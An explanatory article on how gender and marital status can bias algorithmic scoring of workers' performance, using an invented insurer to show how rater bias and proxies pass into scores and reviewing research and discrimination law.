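# Gender and marital status in algorithmic scoring of workers' performance: how they affect scores and what the law allows

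## What is an algorithmic performance score, and how can gender and marital status enter it?

A performance score is a number or grade that a statistical model gives a worker to summarise past work or predict future work. Employers use these scores to help decide bonuses, raises, promotions and discipline. Scoring is one form of algorithmic management, which the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines as the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence, to do all or part of a human manager's traditional tasks. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Employers usually have a worker's gender and marital status on record, and both can affect a score, sometimes in ways that nobody at the company chose.

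Some scores only summarise a worker's record. *The Challenges of Algorithm-Based HR Decision-Making for Personal Integrity* (Leicht-Deobald, Busch and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a balanced scorecard, which tracks figures such as absences and supervisors' feedback using little more than averages and percentages. Other scores predict what a worker might contribute in future. By 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Your raise is now based on next year's performance* (2018), IBM's Watson software was inferring from an employee's experience, projects and training what skills the person might offer in future, and managers considered the resulting rating when deciding on bonuses, pay and promotions. IBM put the accuracy at 96%, but it measured this against its own analysis with HR experts, so a prediction that matched any bias the experts had would have counted as accurate.

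If a descriptive score is wrong about something a worker did, she can point to the record. But a predictive score is based on how other people with similar records turned out, and she may be unlike them.

Scores also differ in how far they determine the decision. At IBM a manager read the rating and then made the decision, which Leicht-Deobald and colleagues call decision support. Under decision automation, no human normally takes part. In practice, decision support can turn into decision automation. At Xerox Services, which scored applicants for call-centre jobs, the head of recruiting reported that some hiring managers no longer wanted to hold interviews. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, studied UK call centres where AI scores can change variable pay by up to 40%, according to union representatives. Some of these workplaces let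 staff ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while in others a review is hard to get. Many managers had only a limited understanding of how the scoring worked, so it is unclear what they add to the decision.

### How common such scores are

The OECD survey is the best source on how widely firms use software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Between June and August 2024, the polling firm Ipsos asked mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States about 15 such uses in workplaces of 20 or more people. According to the OECD's policy brief on the results, 90% of US firms had at least one of them, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The shares using software to evaluate workers were 90%, 35% and 11%, respectively.

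The countries differ most in how many firms use software to help penalise weak performers. The share is 67% in the United States, 4% across the four European countries and 1% in Japan, according to *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026). Software that rewards good performance is used at 83% of US firms and 13% of European ones. Stan attributes the gap to law. The OECD's brief is more cautious and lists regulation alongside the attitudes of firms and workers and the dialogue between them. A survey of this design cannot really separate these factors.

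Many of these tools do not use machine learning. A rule that deducts a point for every late arrival can count as an evaluation tool, just as a model trained on ten years of records does. The OECD warns that laws written for AI therefore cover only some of these tools. The broad definition partly explains the high totals, but AI use is also growing. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a survey in which 42% of EU employers already used AI for staffing decisions, although nearly half distrusted it for that purpose.

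None of the 15 uses in the OECD survey concerns what data goes into a score, so the survey gives no estimate of how many employers include gender or marital status. When asked about bias, US managers commonly believed that the tools reduced it in decisions, while managers in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase. These answers are only the impressions of people who use the tools.

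### From the personnel file to the bonus

Take an invented insurer, Marlow, with 400 claims handlers, half of them women. Marlow wants to pay bonuses by score.

Marlow must first choose a label, the past outcome that the model will reproduce. It can't directly measure whether someone is a good claims handler, so it needs a measurable substitute, such as the manager's annual rating, the number of claims closed, or whether the person stayed two years. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, a submission to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, pointed out that reasonable people will disagree about such definitions and that some can affect protected groups more than others. For example, counting claims closed per year penalizes anyone who took parental leave or worked part-time, while counting claims closed per hour does not. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven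 Discrimination at Work*, observed that counting only what is easy to count undervalues softer skills such as leadership and collaboration.

Marlow picks the manager's rating, on a scale from 1 to 5. This allows rater bias, a difference between groups in the ratings given for the same work. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) cites earlier research in which male peers rated female managers significantly lower than male ones, while female peers rated the two about equally. That research concerned managers, and a gap in ratings proves rater bias only if the work was equally good. Still, the disagreement between male and female raters is hard to explain by the work alone. Marital status can also affect ratings. A manager who expects a newly married woman to cut her hours may rate her lower before she has cut any. For the rest of the example, suppose that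 Marlow's managers rate women 0.2 points lower than men for the same work.

Features are the items of data about each worker that the model takes as inputs. A typical HR system holds pay, hours worked and some measures of performance, according to Leicht-Deobald and colleagues, and vendors now sell packages that merge these with records that firms used to keep separately. Marlow's file also has columns for gender and marital status, which Marlow keeps for payroll and benefits. If Marlow loads the whole file, the model takes both as inputs.

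Gender and marital status can also enter a score through a proxy, a feature that carries information about something else. Days of leave carry some information about gender, and a health plan that covers a spouse reveals a marriage. Evening hours are a less obvious proxy. Kim notes that long or unpredictable hours weigh more on women, who are more often the main carers of their children, and that models treat these schedules as fixed. Some proxies also predict well, which makes them awkward to drop. Barocas and Selbst describe how the company Evolv found that commuting distance was one of the best predictors of who would quit. Evolv left it out because where people live in the United States is closely tied to race, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be before it becomes worrying.

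Information missing from the file also matters. The file may show that a handler works four days a week but not that she gets the most difficult claims on those days. The model can then account for her part-time schedule but not for the difficulty of her claims. If part-time handlers are mostly women, its scores will be less accurate for women than for men.

Now Marlow fits the model. A simple version is a weighted sum:

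score = a + b₁ × (claims closed per hour) + b₂ × (error rate) + b₃ × (evening hours) + c × (woman)

The last term is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The software sets the constant a and the weights b₁, b₂, b₃ and c to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the managers' past ratings. If the other features capture the quality of the work, c comes out at about −0.2. This penalty arises, without anyone at Marlow typing it in, because the software fits the formula to the ratings as if they were correct, and subtracting 0.2 from every woman's score brings the scores closer to those ratings. In a model of this kind, women's average score in the training data equals the average rating managers gave them, and the same is true for men, so the whole gap in the ratings passes into the scores.

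Such a formula can obscure the effect of marital status. Suppose managers add 0.1 to married men's ratings and subtract 0.1 from married women's, and equal shares of men and women are married. A single "married" term then gets a weight of about zero because the two effects cancel, and an analyst who looks only at that weight will conclude that marriage has no effect. The penalty appears once the formula has a separate term for married women. Decision trees, models that divide staff into smaller and smaller groups, can detect the combined effect of gender and marital status without a separate term.

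The number of people in each group also affects the scores. If only a dozen of Marlow's senior handlers are women, the fitted weights will mostly reflect the qualities of successful men. Barocas and Selbst made this point about older workers. If the few older workers who excel have different backgrounds from the many younger workers who do, the model is unlikely to give much weight to the older workers' qualities.

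Once the weights are fixed, Marlow can apply the formula to the year just ended. This gives each worker a descriptive score, in effect an estimate of the rating a manager would have given. Marlow could instead fit the formula to predict next year's ratings from this year's features. The score would then also reflect changes that tend to happen between the two years. If women with young children have often moved to shorter hours and then received lower ratings, a woman whose record resembles theirs would lose points now, even though she may never reduce her hours.

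The last step turns scores into money, and the rule Marlow picks can widen the gap considerably. Suppose men average 3.5 and women 3.3, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. A bonus proportional to the score would give women about 6% less than men on average. A fixed bonus for everyone who scores 4.0 or more would go to about 16% of the men and 8% of the women. The gap is wider under the second rule because a small difference in average scores makes a large relative difference in the share of each group above a high cut-off.

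Ranking has a similar effect, since only a fixed share of workers, those ranked highest, get the bonus. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* that Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened relative ranking since 2022. The paper also reports that in 2026 US federal policy began to permit forced distributions across the broader civil service. These cap how many employees may receive each rating.

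Marlow might prefer to let managers set the bonus after seeing the score, but their judgement can bring bias back in even if the score was fair. Castilla and Benard's *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* reports three experiments in which 445 people with managerial experience recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals for employee profiles. The experiments varied the employees' gender and whether the company described itself as meritocratic. When it did, participants recommended a larger bonus for a man than for an equally performing woman. The employees and bonuses were fictional, so the size of the effect in a real firm is uncertain, but the finding gives companies reason to doubt that talk of merit will keep their managers fair.

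This year's bonus also becomes part of next year's file. If Marlow uses current salary as a feature, an old biased rating can keep lowering a score long after the manager who gave it has left. Kim recalls the case of Lilly Ledbetter, who worked for the tyre maker Goodyear for nearly twenty years. She alleged that supervisors had rated her poorly because of her sex and that those ratings kept her pay below her male colleagues' throughout her time there. The US Supreme Court dismissed her claim in 2007 because no discriminatory pay decision fell within the 180 days before she filed her complaint. Congress overturned the ruling by statute in 2009.

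### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination, and each of the routes just described falls under one of them. Disparate treatment, one of the two, means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts employers' decisions. As of December 2026, sex is a protected attribute almost everywhere, while marital status is one only under some laws. The EU and UK counterpart of disparate treatment is direct discrimination. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) divides disparate treatment into formal and intentional kinds. Marlow's formula is the formal kind because it takes 0.2 points off a handler's score for being a woman, whatever anyone at the company intended.

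Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. EU and UK law call it indirect discrimination. If Marlow dropped the gender column but kept evening hours, the formula would treat every handler alike. Fewer women would still reach the cut-off because they work fewer evenings than men, even though they close as many claims per hour. Barocas and Selbst explained in 2015 how such a case proceeds under Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination. The worker first shows the disproportionate effect. The employer can then argue business necessity, meaning that the practice is job-related and needed for the business. The worker can still respond with a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity. Marlow would have to explain why evenings matter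 when claims per hour already measures output. US federal policy on these cases has changed since 2015.

The two ideas can conflict. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes this as a paradox, because an employer must ignore the protected attribute to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. If Marlow deletes gender from its records, the formula can no longer subtract points for it directly, but Marlow also loses the simplest way to find out how the evening hours affect women's and men's scores.

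## Do gender and marital status predict performance, and what do they stand in for?

In published models of employee performance, gender and marital status usually rank near the bottom of the list of useful features. This is limited evidence that they matter little, because most of the models predict a supervisor's rating, several use small or invented datasets, and hardly any compare predictions with and without the two attributes. Research outside machine learning does find differences in hours, pay and ratings between men and women and between married and single men. What these differences mean for a score depends on their cause. Higher ratings for married men, for example, could reflect better work or supervisors' preference for married men, and marital status predicts performance only in the first case.

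### What the published models found

The most informative of these studies uses real staff and real ratings. Chou, Yang and Lu (2024), in *A Performance Key Features Analysis Model Based on Corporate Sustainability Micro-foundation*, studied 424 employees of a Taiwanese fashion manufacturer, of whom 77% were women and 40% were married. They fitted five kinds of decision-tree model to predict the supervisor's rating for the year, in four grades, and ranked 19 features by importance in each model. The features included gender, marital status, age, tenure, the previous year's rating and answers to a questionnaire on matters such as hope and job satisfaction. Averaged over the five models, gender ranked last and marital status 16th. But marital status ranked anywhere from 11th to 18th depending on the algorithm, even though the data were the same.

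The models were not very accurate either. They put between 52% and 64% of the test employees in the right grade. Guessing that everyone would get last year's grade again would have been right for 252 of the 424 employees, or 59%. Three of the five models did worse than this, and the best did better by only three or four employees in a test group of 85. Because the models add so little to last year's rating, a low rank in one of them does not tell us much.

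Last year's rating also makes gender's low rank hard to interpret, because gender could rank last whether supervisors at this firm were fair or consistently unfair. If they mark women down every year, the previous rating already reflects that penalty, so adding gender to the model does little to improve its predictions.

*A model for personnel selection with a data mining approach* (Azar, Sebt and colleagues, 2013) used the records of 711 people hired by an Iranian bank to try to predict two outcomes, one of which was the bank's performance rating, sorted into seven grades. Three decision trees predicted this grade correctly for 61% to 98% of the training employees, but for only 21% to 24% of 161 other employees. The trees had overfitted, meaning that they had learned chance patterns in the training data. The ratings may have contained little for the trees to learn, since six of the seven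 grades lay between 90 and 100 points out of 100. Azar and colleagues concluded that the bank was not running its appraisal system properly, and they stopped using the rating as an outcome.

Their other label was promotion, measured by how far each person had risen since joining. Trees for this label were right about 73% of the time on new employees. Azar and colleagues reported that age, gender and marital status had no effect on promotion, but their evidence shows only that none of the three appears in the rules they kept, each of which covered at least 50 employees. If the bank was slow to promote married women with a certain degree, for example, a rule describing this could easily have covered too few employees to be kept.

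Promotions are also hard to learn from when few people get them. Ibrahim, Ridwan and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the CatBoost Classifier with other Machine Learning Methods*, trained promotion models on 38,312 staff records from a data-science competition. Their best models were 94% accurate, but 92% of the staff had received no promotion, so predicting no promotion for everyone would have been 92% accurate. They named division, schooling abroad, region, qualifications and years of work as influential features, but not gender or marital status. However, they supported some of these choices with counts of promoted staff, such as the large number in Nigeria's South-West, and a region with many staff will have many promotions even if its promotion rate is ordinary.

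### The IBM dataset

IBM HR Analytics Employee Attrition & Performance is a free, easily found public dataset with gender, marital status and a performance rating in one table. Researchers have published models of employee performance trained on it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in research on bias, lists it with gender as its sensitive feature.

IBM's data scientists made up the employees in this dataset to demonstrate the company's analytics software. The survey describes the data as fictional, as do two dataset pages, OpenML's *IBM-HR-Analytics-Employee-Attrition--Performance* (2022) and tidymodels' *Job attrition*. IBM has not documented how it generated the 1,470 rows.

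The performance ratings in this invented data use a scale from 1 ("low") to 4 ("outstanding"), but only 3 ("excellent") and 4 occur, as The AI Governance Lab's *Datasheet — RetainIQ Training Data (IBM HR Attrition)* points out. A model trained on these ratings can learn to tell "excellent" from "outstanding", but it can't learn anything about poor performance because the data contains no examples of it.

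The rating also seems to be predictable from the pay rise. In the ten sample rows that tidymodels prints, the four employees rated 4 all have rises of 20% or more, and the six rated 3 all have rises of 15% or less. If the whole file follows this pattern, a model that has the pay rise as a feature can predict the rating almost perfectly. Such a model would be useless in a real firm, because the rise usually comes after the rating and depends on it.

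Any finding about whether marital status mattered for performance in the IBM data therefore reflects how IBM's staff filled in a table, and so does any accuracy figure. The dataset is fine for teaching or for checking that code runs, but it should not count as evidence about workers.

### How to test whether an attribute helps

Most of these studies rely on feature importance, a measure of how much a model used each feature. In a decision tree, a feature gains importance whenever splitting the staff by it produces groups with more similar ratings. *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (2018), which describes an entry in a competition to predict families' life outcomes, defines importance this way and warns that the values do not correspond to causal effects. For example, marital status could be important only because married staff tend to be older and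 more experienced.

Importance is also a poor guide to usefulness. Analysts often calculate it on the training data, where an overfitted tree assigns importance to features that won't help predict new employees' performance. Features that carry the same information divide the importance between them, so a useful one can rank low because the model partly relied on another. Age also has many more chances than gender to look useful by luck, because a tree can split staff at dozens of ages but has only one possible split on a two-value gender column. In the Taiwanese data, both gender and marital status had two values.

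A better test is to train the model twice on the same employees, once with the attribute and once without it, and compare how accurately the two versions predict the performance of employees left out of the training. The analyst repeats this with different random splits of the staff to see whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Gender and marital status need separate tests and a joint one, because the effect of marriage may differ between men and women.

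Bajhzer, Alsenani and colleagues (2026), in *ANN-Based Employee Performance Prediction*, came close to running this test. They trained neural networks on three public HR datasets, with and without some of the features that correlated least with the label. In a dataset of 311 employees, they removed marital status, race and the manager's name, and accuracy rose from 93.6% to 96.8%. In another, of 1,200 employees, they removed gender, educational background, job satisfaction and the number of recent trainings, and accuracy rose from 81.1% to 83.9%. The networks did not need the removed features to reach their original accuracy. But because Bajhzer and colleagues removed several features at once, gender might have slightly improved accuracy while another feature reduced it by more. The gains are also small, equal to about three more correct predictions in the first test set and ten in the second.

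The data raise doubts too. The smaller dataset appears to be one that AIHR's *7 HR Data Sets for People Analytics* describes as created by two instructors for a graduate HR course. In the third dataset, which has 17,417 employees, the label is the average score in training courses, which is quite different from performance at work.

Even a clean test can miss an effect that costs people a lot of money. At Marlow, the invented insurer, managers rate women 0.2 points too low. Suppose that no other feature hints at gender. A model without the gender column then predicts ratings 0.1 too high for women and 0.1 too low for men. This adds 0.1², or 0.01, to its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings. If the error is 0.36 with the gender column, it is 0.37 without it. In a test on 80 handlers, chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size,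 so Marlow might well conclude that gender is irrelevant. Yet the same 0.2 points made women half as likely as men to get the fixed bonus.

The test shows only whether an attribute helps to predict the label, not why. At Marlow, gender helps because the managers are biased. An employer that finds that gender or marital status improves its model still has to find out the reason.

### Hours and care duties

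The simplest explanation is that men and women work different hours. *Why Do Women Earn Less Than Men?* (Bolotnyy and Emanuel, 2022) studied bus and train operators at Boston's transit authority, where men and women have the same tasks, hourly wages and promotion schedule under a union contract. Women still earned 89 cents for every dollar men earned, because they took more unpaid time off and worked less overtime.

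Azmat and Ferrer, in *Gender Gaps in Performance* (2017), found that male associates at US law firms billed 10% more hours than female associates and brought in more than twice as much revenue from new clients, both of which firms treat as measures of performance. Much of the difference came from having young children, which affected women's work more than men's, and from how strongly the lawyers hoped to become partners.

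In workplaces like these, gender does predict how much work people do in a year. If the employer wants to reward that total, then that total is the right label and gender is a valid predictor of it. But gender isn't a necessary predictor, because it stands in for hours, which the employer already has in its payroll. Once the model includes hours, gender should add much less to its predictions.

Gender is a crude substitute for working hours. If women's yearly output averaged 0.4 standard deviations below men's, and both groups followed a bell curve of the same width, a randomly chosen woman would still outproduce a randomly chosen man 39% of the time. A model that relied on gender would underrate women who work long hours and overrate men who don't.

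If the employer wants to reward how well people work, though, the yearly total is the wrong label. Gender would predict that total very well, and the better it predicted the total, the more the score would measure time at work instead of quality.

Whether output per hour differs is harder to establish. In *Motherhood and the Gender Productivity Gap* (2023), Gallen used Danish records linking firms to their employees to estimate how output varied with the makeup of a firm's workforce. Mothers earned less than men, and their estimated productivity was lower by a similar amount. Women without children also earned less than men, but lower productivity did not explain the gap. The method relies on the strong assumption that firms with many mothers do not differ from other firms in other ways that reduce output. If Gallen's estimates are right, a model that records gender but not motherhood would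 group mothers with other women and underrate those without children.

### Does marriage make men more productive?

Married men earn more than comparable single men, a gap that economists call the marriage premium. It could arise from selection, if men who do well at work are more likely to marry. Marriage could also raise output, perhaps because a wife takes over housework or a man with a family to support puts in more effort. Or employers may favour married men.

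In *Does Marriage Really Make Men More Productive?* (1991), Korenman and Neumark examined both pay and ratings. In a national survey of young American men, married men earned about 11% more than similar single men. When Korenman and Neumark followed the same men over several years, which removes any fixed differences between those who marry and those who don't, the premium fell to about 6%. Wages rose gradually after the wedding, as one would expect if married men were slowly getting better at their jobs.

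Their second data set, from the personnel file of a large US manufacturer, is more relevant to performance scores. It covered managers and professionals. Married and single men in the same job grade earned almost the same, but married men were more often in the higher grades. Supervisors gave married men better ratings, and the firm promoted people with better ratings. Among men with equal ratings, married men were no more likely to be promoted.

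At this firm, marital status predicted the rating, which many employers would use as the label. Married men may have worked better and been rated accordingly, or supervisors may have rated them higher because a family man looked more dependable. Korenman and Neumark's comparison of promotions cannot separate these explanations, because any favouritism would already be in the ratings.

Later research has not settled how much of the pay premium is due to marriage itself. Antonovics and Town, in *Are All the Good Men Married?* (2004), compared identical twins, who share their genes and usually their upbringing. They estimated that marriage raised men's wages by as much as 27%, and found little sign that men who would have earned more anyway were more likely to marry. But the sample was small, and twins who differ in marital status may also differ in other ways that affect their pay.

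Ludwig and Brüderl reached the opposite conclusion in *Is There a Male Marital Wage Premium?* (2018). Earlier studies that followed men over time had allowed for the possibility that men who marry start out with higher wages, but not that their wages were already growing faster. Ludwig and Brüderl allowed for a different rate of wage growth for each man in a long-running US survey and found no evidence that marriage raised wages. This result is more convincing because it accounts for the gradual rise in wages that had looked like the best evidence of a real effect.

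All of this evidence concerns wages, which employers set. In *Wages, Productivity, and Worker Characteristics* (1999), Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske tried to measure output instead. They linked US manufacturing plants to census data on their workers and estimated how much each group added to production. Workers who had ever married earned more than those who had not, and were more productive by a similar margin. Women earned less than men, and differences in productivity could not explain the whole gap. Plant-level estimates are weak evidence about individuals, but they count against the idea that the marriage premium is only favouritism.

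Marital status would be a valid predictor of performance whether better workers are more likely to marry (selection) or marriage itself improves their work, provided that the label measures the work correctly. Under selection, whatever makes a man both a good worker and likely to marry should already show in his past results, so a model that has those results gains little from knowing that he is married. If marriage itself improves his work, knowing that he has recently married would help predict the coming year's performance beyond what last year's record shows. Given Ludwig and Brüderl's result, an employer should not count on that improvement in prediction.

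Findings about men should not be applied to women either. Researchers studying women have paid more attention to children than to marriage. In *The Wage Penalty for Motherhood* (2001), Budig and England estimated that American women's hourly wages fell by about 7% for each child. Roughly a third of this came from lost work experience. The rest might have reflected mothers' output or employers' prejudice, but wage data could not show which.

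### Bias in the ratings

Experiments can test whether people judge equally good workers differently, because the researcher controls how good the work is. Correll, Benard and Paik, in *Getting a Job* (2007), asked 192 undergraduates to assess two equally qualified applicants for a marketing job. The applicants were of the same gender and race, but one was a parent. Participants judged the mothers less competent and less committed than the women without children, and proposed starting salaries about $11,000 lower. They recommended hiring 47% of the mothers and 84% of the other women. They also allowed mothers fewer late arrivals and required a higher test score from them. Fathers were not penalized in these ways, and did better than other men on some measures.

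Because students are not managers, Correll, Benard and Paik also sent 1,276 applications to 638 real employers. Women without children received 2.1 times as many callbacks as equally qualified mothers. *The Motherhood Penalty in Context* (Ishizuka, 2021) again found fewer callbacks for mothers in the United States, in both low-wage and professional jobs, but *Do Employers Prefer Fathers?* (Bygren, Erlandsson and Gähler, 2017) found no penalty in Sweden. The bias therefore seems to depend on the country, and perhaps on its parental leave and childcare, so an employer cannot assume that its managers either have or lack it.

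Marriage alone can have a similar effect. In Jordan and Zitek's experiments (*Marital Status Bias in Perceptions of Employees*, 2012), participants expected a woman's performance and dedication to fall after she married, and a man's dedication to rise. If supervisors share these expectations, marital status will predict their ratings, as Korenman and Neumark observed among men, whether or not anyone's work has changed.

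Participants in these experiments judge strangers on paper, while a supervisor who has watched someone work for a year has much more to go on. Roth, Purvis and Bobko's *A Meta-Analysis of Gender Group Differences for Measures of Job Performance in Field Studies* (2012) found that women in real workplaces received slightly higher ratings than men, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is the best reason to doubt that every rating is biased against women. It doesn't prove that ratings are fair, since women may have done even better work than their ratings suggest, and an average can hide firms or jobs where the bias is strong.

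In some firms, the bias is in the pay decisions that follow the rating. In *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers* (2008), Castilla studied almost 9,000 support staff at a large US service company and found that women received smaller raises than men with the same rating, job, work unit and supervisor. The difference was less than half a percent of salary a year, but it builds up over a career. The company later made managers more accountable for raises and pay decisions more visible within the firm, and Castilla reported in *Accounting for the Gap* (2015) that the disparity had shrunk. Joshi, Son and Roh found a similar pattern across many workplaces in *When Can Women Close the Gap?* (2015), where differences between men and women in pay and other rewards were 14 times as large as differences in performance evaluations.

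At Castilla's company, a model trained to predict raises would therefore have learned to score women lower, while a model trained on the ratings would have avoided at least that part of the problem. Salary growth and promotions reflect the manager's opinion and whatever happened afterwards. They are still tempting as training labels because every firm records them and they look more objective than a manager's opinion.

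Ratings of future performance seem to disadvantage women more than ratings of past performance. In *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, first circulated in 2021, Benson, Li and Shue studied nearly 30,000 management-track employees of a North American retail chain. Supervisors rated each employee's performance over the past year and potential to succeed in a bigger job. Women received higher ratings than men for performance but lower ratings for potential. They were about 14% less likely to be promoted, and the difference in potential ratings accounted for 30% to 50% of that gap.

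Benson, Li and Shue checked whether supervisors' ratings of potential matched later performance. Women went on to receive higher performance ratings than men whom supervisors had judged to have the same potential. This was also true of women whom the firm promoted. When women outperformed the forecast, supervisors still gave them low ratings for potential the following year. Fear that women would leave does not explain these low ratings, because women were less likely to quit than men.

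This check relies on supervisors' later ratings, which may themselves contain errors. For instance, if supervisors rated women generously to make up for passing them over, the ratings would overstate the women's lead. The study also covers only one company, although Roth, Purvis and Bobko found the same reversal in their wider collection, where men were rated higher on promotion potential and women on performance.

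With a label like this, the usual test of a predictor, whether it improves accuracy on new cases, is misleading. Adding gender to a model trained on the chain's potential ratings would probably make it predict those ratings more accurately, even for new employees, as long as the same supervisors rated them. To find the mistake, the chain would have to compare the scores with something the supervisors did not decide, such as sales or error counts for people doing the same job.

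## If the two columns are deleted, does the model stop using them?

Once an employer deletes the gender and marital status columns, its model must give the same score to two workers whose records are otherwise identical. It can still score women lower, because the remaining features reveal some of the deleted information. How much of the penalty remains depends on how strongly the ratings depended on gender and how well the other features predict it. An employer needs the gender column to measure either one.

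### A feature list without gender or marital status

Oracle, which sells HR software to large companies, published a list of the features that one of its products used to predict performance and resignations. The newest version of the list, *Predictive Attributes*, is from a 2023 update and has more than 60 entries. It leaves out gender and marital status but includes days of leave in the previous year, sick days, normal start and finish times, working hours per day, full-time share, and willingness to relocate within the country or abroad.

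According to Oracle's *How High Performance is Predicted*, the software collected such values for all employees and built a model from the patterns it found. For example, if people in a certain job and grade had performed well, it predicted better performance for others in that job and grade. In a blog post about its analytics software, Oracle also wrote that absences "can be a strong indicator of performance".

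Several of these features could be proxies for gender or marital status. Leave and full-time share correlate with gender wherever women take more parental leave or work part-time more often. Willingness to relocate may correlate with marital status, since a worker whose spouse has a job nearby has a reason to stay. Gaps in employment, which came up in the US case Mobley v. Workday, could also be a proxy. But Oracle's documents don't show that these features lowered anyone's score unfairly, and a feature that correlates with gender at one firm may not at another.

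The list also describes a discontinued product. Oracle's *Workforce Predictions Removed Feature* announced its end with an update in 2024. Before then, employers could remove features from the models and, in some installations, add their own, according to Oracle's *Guidelines for Managing Predictive Models*, so the standard list doesn't show what any particular employer's model contained.

### Where the penalty goes

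Marlow, the invented insurer, has 400 claims handlers, half of them women. Suppose that 40% of the women (80) and 20% of the men (40) took long leave last year. Men who took no long leave have an average rating of 3.6. The average is 0.5 lower for men who took long leave, and women average 0.2 less than men with the same leave status. The 0.2 gap is the managers' bias from the earlier example. The 0.5 gap might also be bias, or it might reflect the work, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

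Men then average 3.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 3.5, and women average 3.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.2. The penalty for being a woman accounts for 0.20 of the 0.30 gap, and women's more frequent leave accounts for the other 0.10. A linear model with both columns recovers these two penalties, and its scores have the same gap.

Now Marlow deletes the gender column and fits the model again. The omitted-variable formula, a standard result in statistics, gives the new weight on leave:

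new weight on leave = old weight on leave + (weight on woman) × Cov(leave, woman) / Var(leave)

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two columns rise and fall together, and Var is the variance, which measures how spread out one column's values are. Žliobaitė and Custers (2016), in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*, derived the formula for a model of salaries. When both columns contain only zeros and ones, the fraction equals the share of women among those who took leave minus the share of women among those who didn't. At Marlow, women are 80 of the 120 handlers who took leave (66.7%) and 120 of the 280 who didn't (42.9%), so the fraction is 0.238. The new weight is −0.5 + (−0.2 × 0.238), or about −0.55.

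The penalty for leave has grown by about 10%, although the managers treat leave exactly as before. Women's average score is now lower than men's by 0.548 × (0.4 − 0.2), or about 0.11. Deletion has removed most of the original gap. Of the remaining gap, 0.10 comes from leave itself and about 0.01 is part of the old gender penalty, which the model now applies through the leave column.

### Why more features bring back more of the gap

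In effect, the new model infers each handler's gender from whether they took leave. Of the handlers who took leave, 66.7% are women, so the model subtracts 66.7% of the 0.2 penalty from their scores, along with the 0.5 for leave. It subtracts 42.9% of the penalty from everyone else's scores. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) shows the same effect in insurance pricing, where a model without the protected attribute implicitly infers it from the customer's other details.

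These guesses are poor because leave is the only clue. The average guess is 52.4% for women and 47.6% for men, a difference of 0.048. Multiplying that by the 0.2 penalty gives about 0.01, which is the score gap that returned.

Suppose Marlow adds full-time share, evening hours and a column for health plans that cover a spouse, and that none of these affects the ratings once leave and gender are known. The new columns then help the model only by improving its guess of each worker's gender. If the average estimated probability of being a woman becomes 75% for women and 25% for men, half of the gender penalty returns and the gap rises to 0.20. If the features together identify gender perfectly, the whole penalty returns and the gap is 0.30, the same as before Marlow deleted the gender column.

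In a linear model, the difference between the two average guesses equals R², the share of the variation in the gender column that the other features explain. So for Marlow:

gap without the gender column = 0.10 + 0.20 × R²

Adding a feature can never lower R² in the training data. This is why Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, expected proxy discrimination to grow as data sets and models get bigger. A model with 60 inputs, or one that can combine its inputs in complicated ways, has far more chances to reconstruct a deleted column than a formula with three inputs.

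### Estimating with gender and scoring without it

Marlow could also delete the leave column, but this simple model would then have no inputs left. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that keeps such features and removes only their use as proxies.

The employer first fits the model with gender included, so that the software can separate the penalty for leave from the penalty for being a woman. The employer then scores everyone with the workforce average in the gender column. At Marlow that average is 0.5, so the formula is 3.6 − 0.5 × (long leave) − 0.2 × 0.5. A handler who took no long leave gets 3.5 and one who did gets 3.0, whatever their gender. The average gap between women and men is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

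| Handler | Average rating | Score after deleting gender | Score by Pope and Sydnor's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, no long leave | 3.60 | 3.51 | 3.50 |
| Woman, no long leave | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.50 |
| Man, long leave | 3.10 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| Woman, long leave | 2.90 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| Gap between men's and women's averages | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

After the two columns are deleted, men who took leave score 0.13 below the ratings their managers gave them. They lose more than anyone else because the model treats leave as a sign that a worker is probably a woman. Pope and Sydnor's method removes this extra loss, but these men still score 0.10 below their ratings because the method gives men and women the same score for the same record.

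The method reduces accuracy very little here, adding about 0.0005 to the mean squared error compared with simple deletion. Deleting leave as well as gender would add about 0.063, more than a hundred times as much. Error is measured against the managers' ratings, so even a departure that corrects their bias counts as an error.

A more general version works for models that are not simple sums. The employer scores each worker twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and averages the two scores using the same weights for everybody. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* describes this method for insurance, following earlier work by Lindholm and colleagues. A model without the gender column also averages the two scores, but it gives more weight to the woman's score when a worker's record looks like a woman's. The natural weights for the corrected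 version are the shares of men and women in the workforce, though an employer may need to adjust them so that the average score still matches the average rating.

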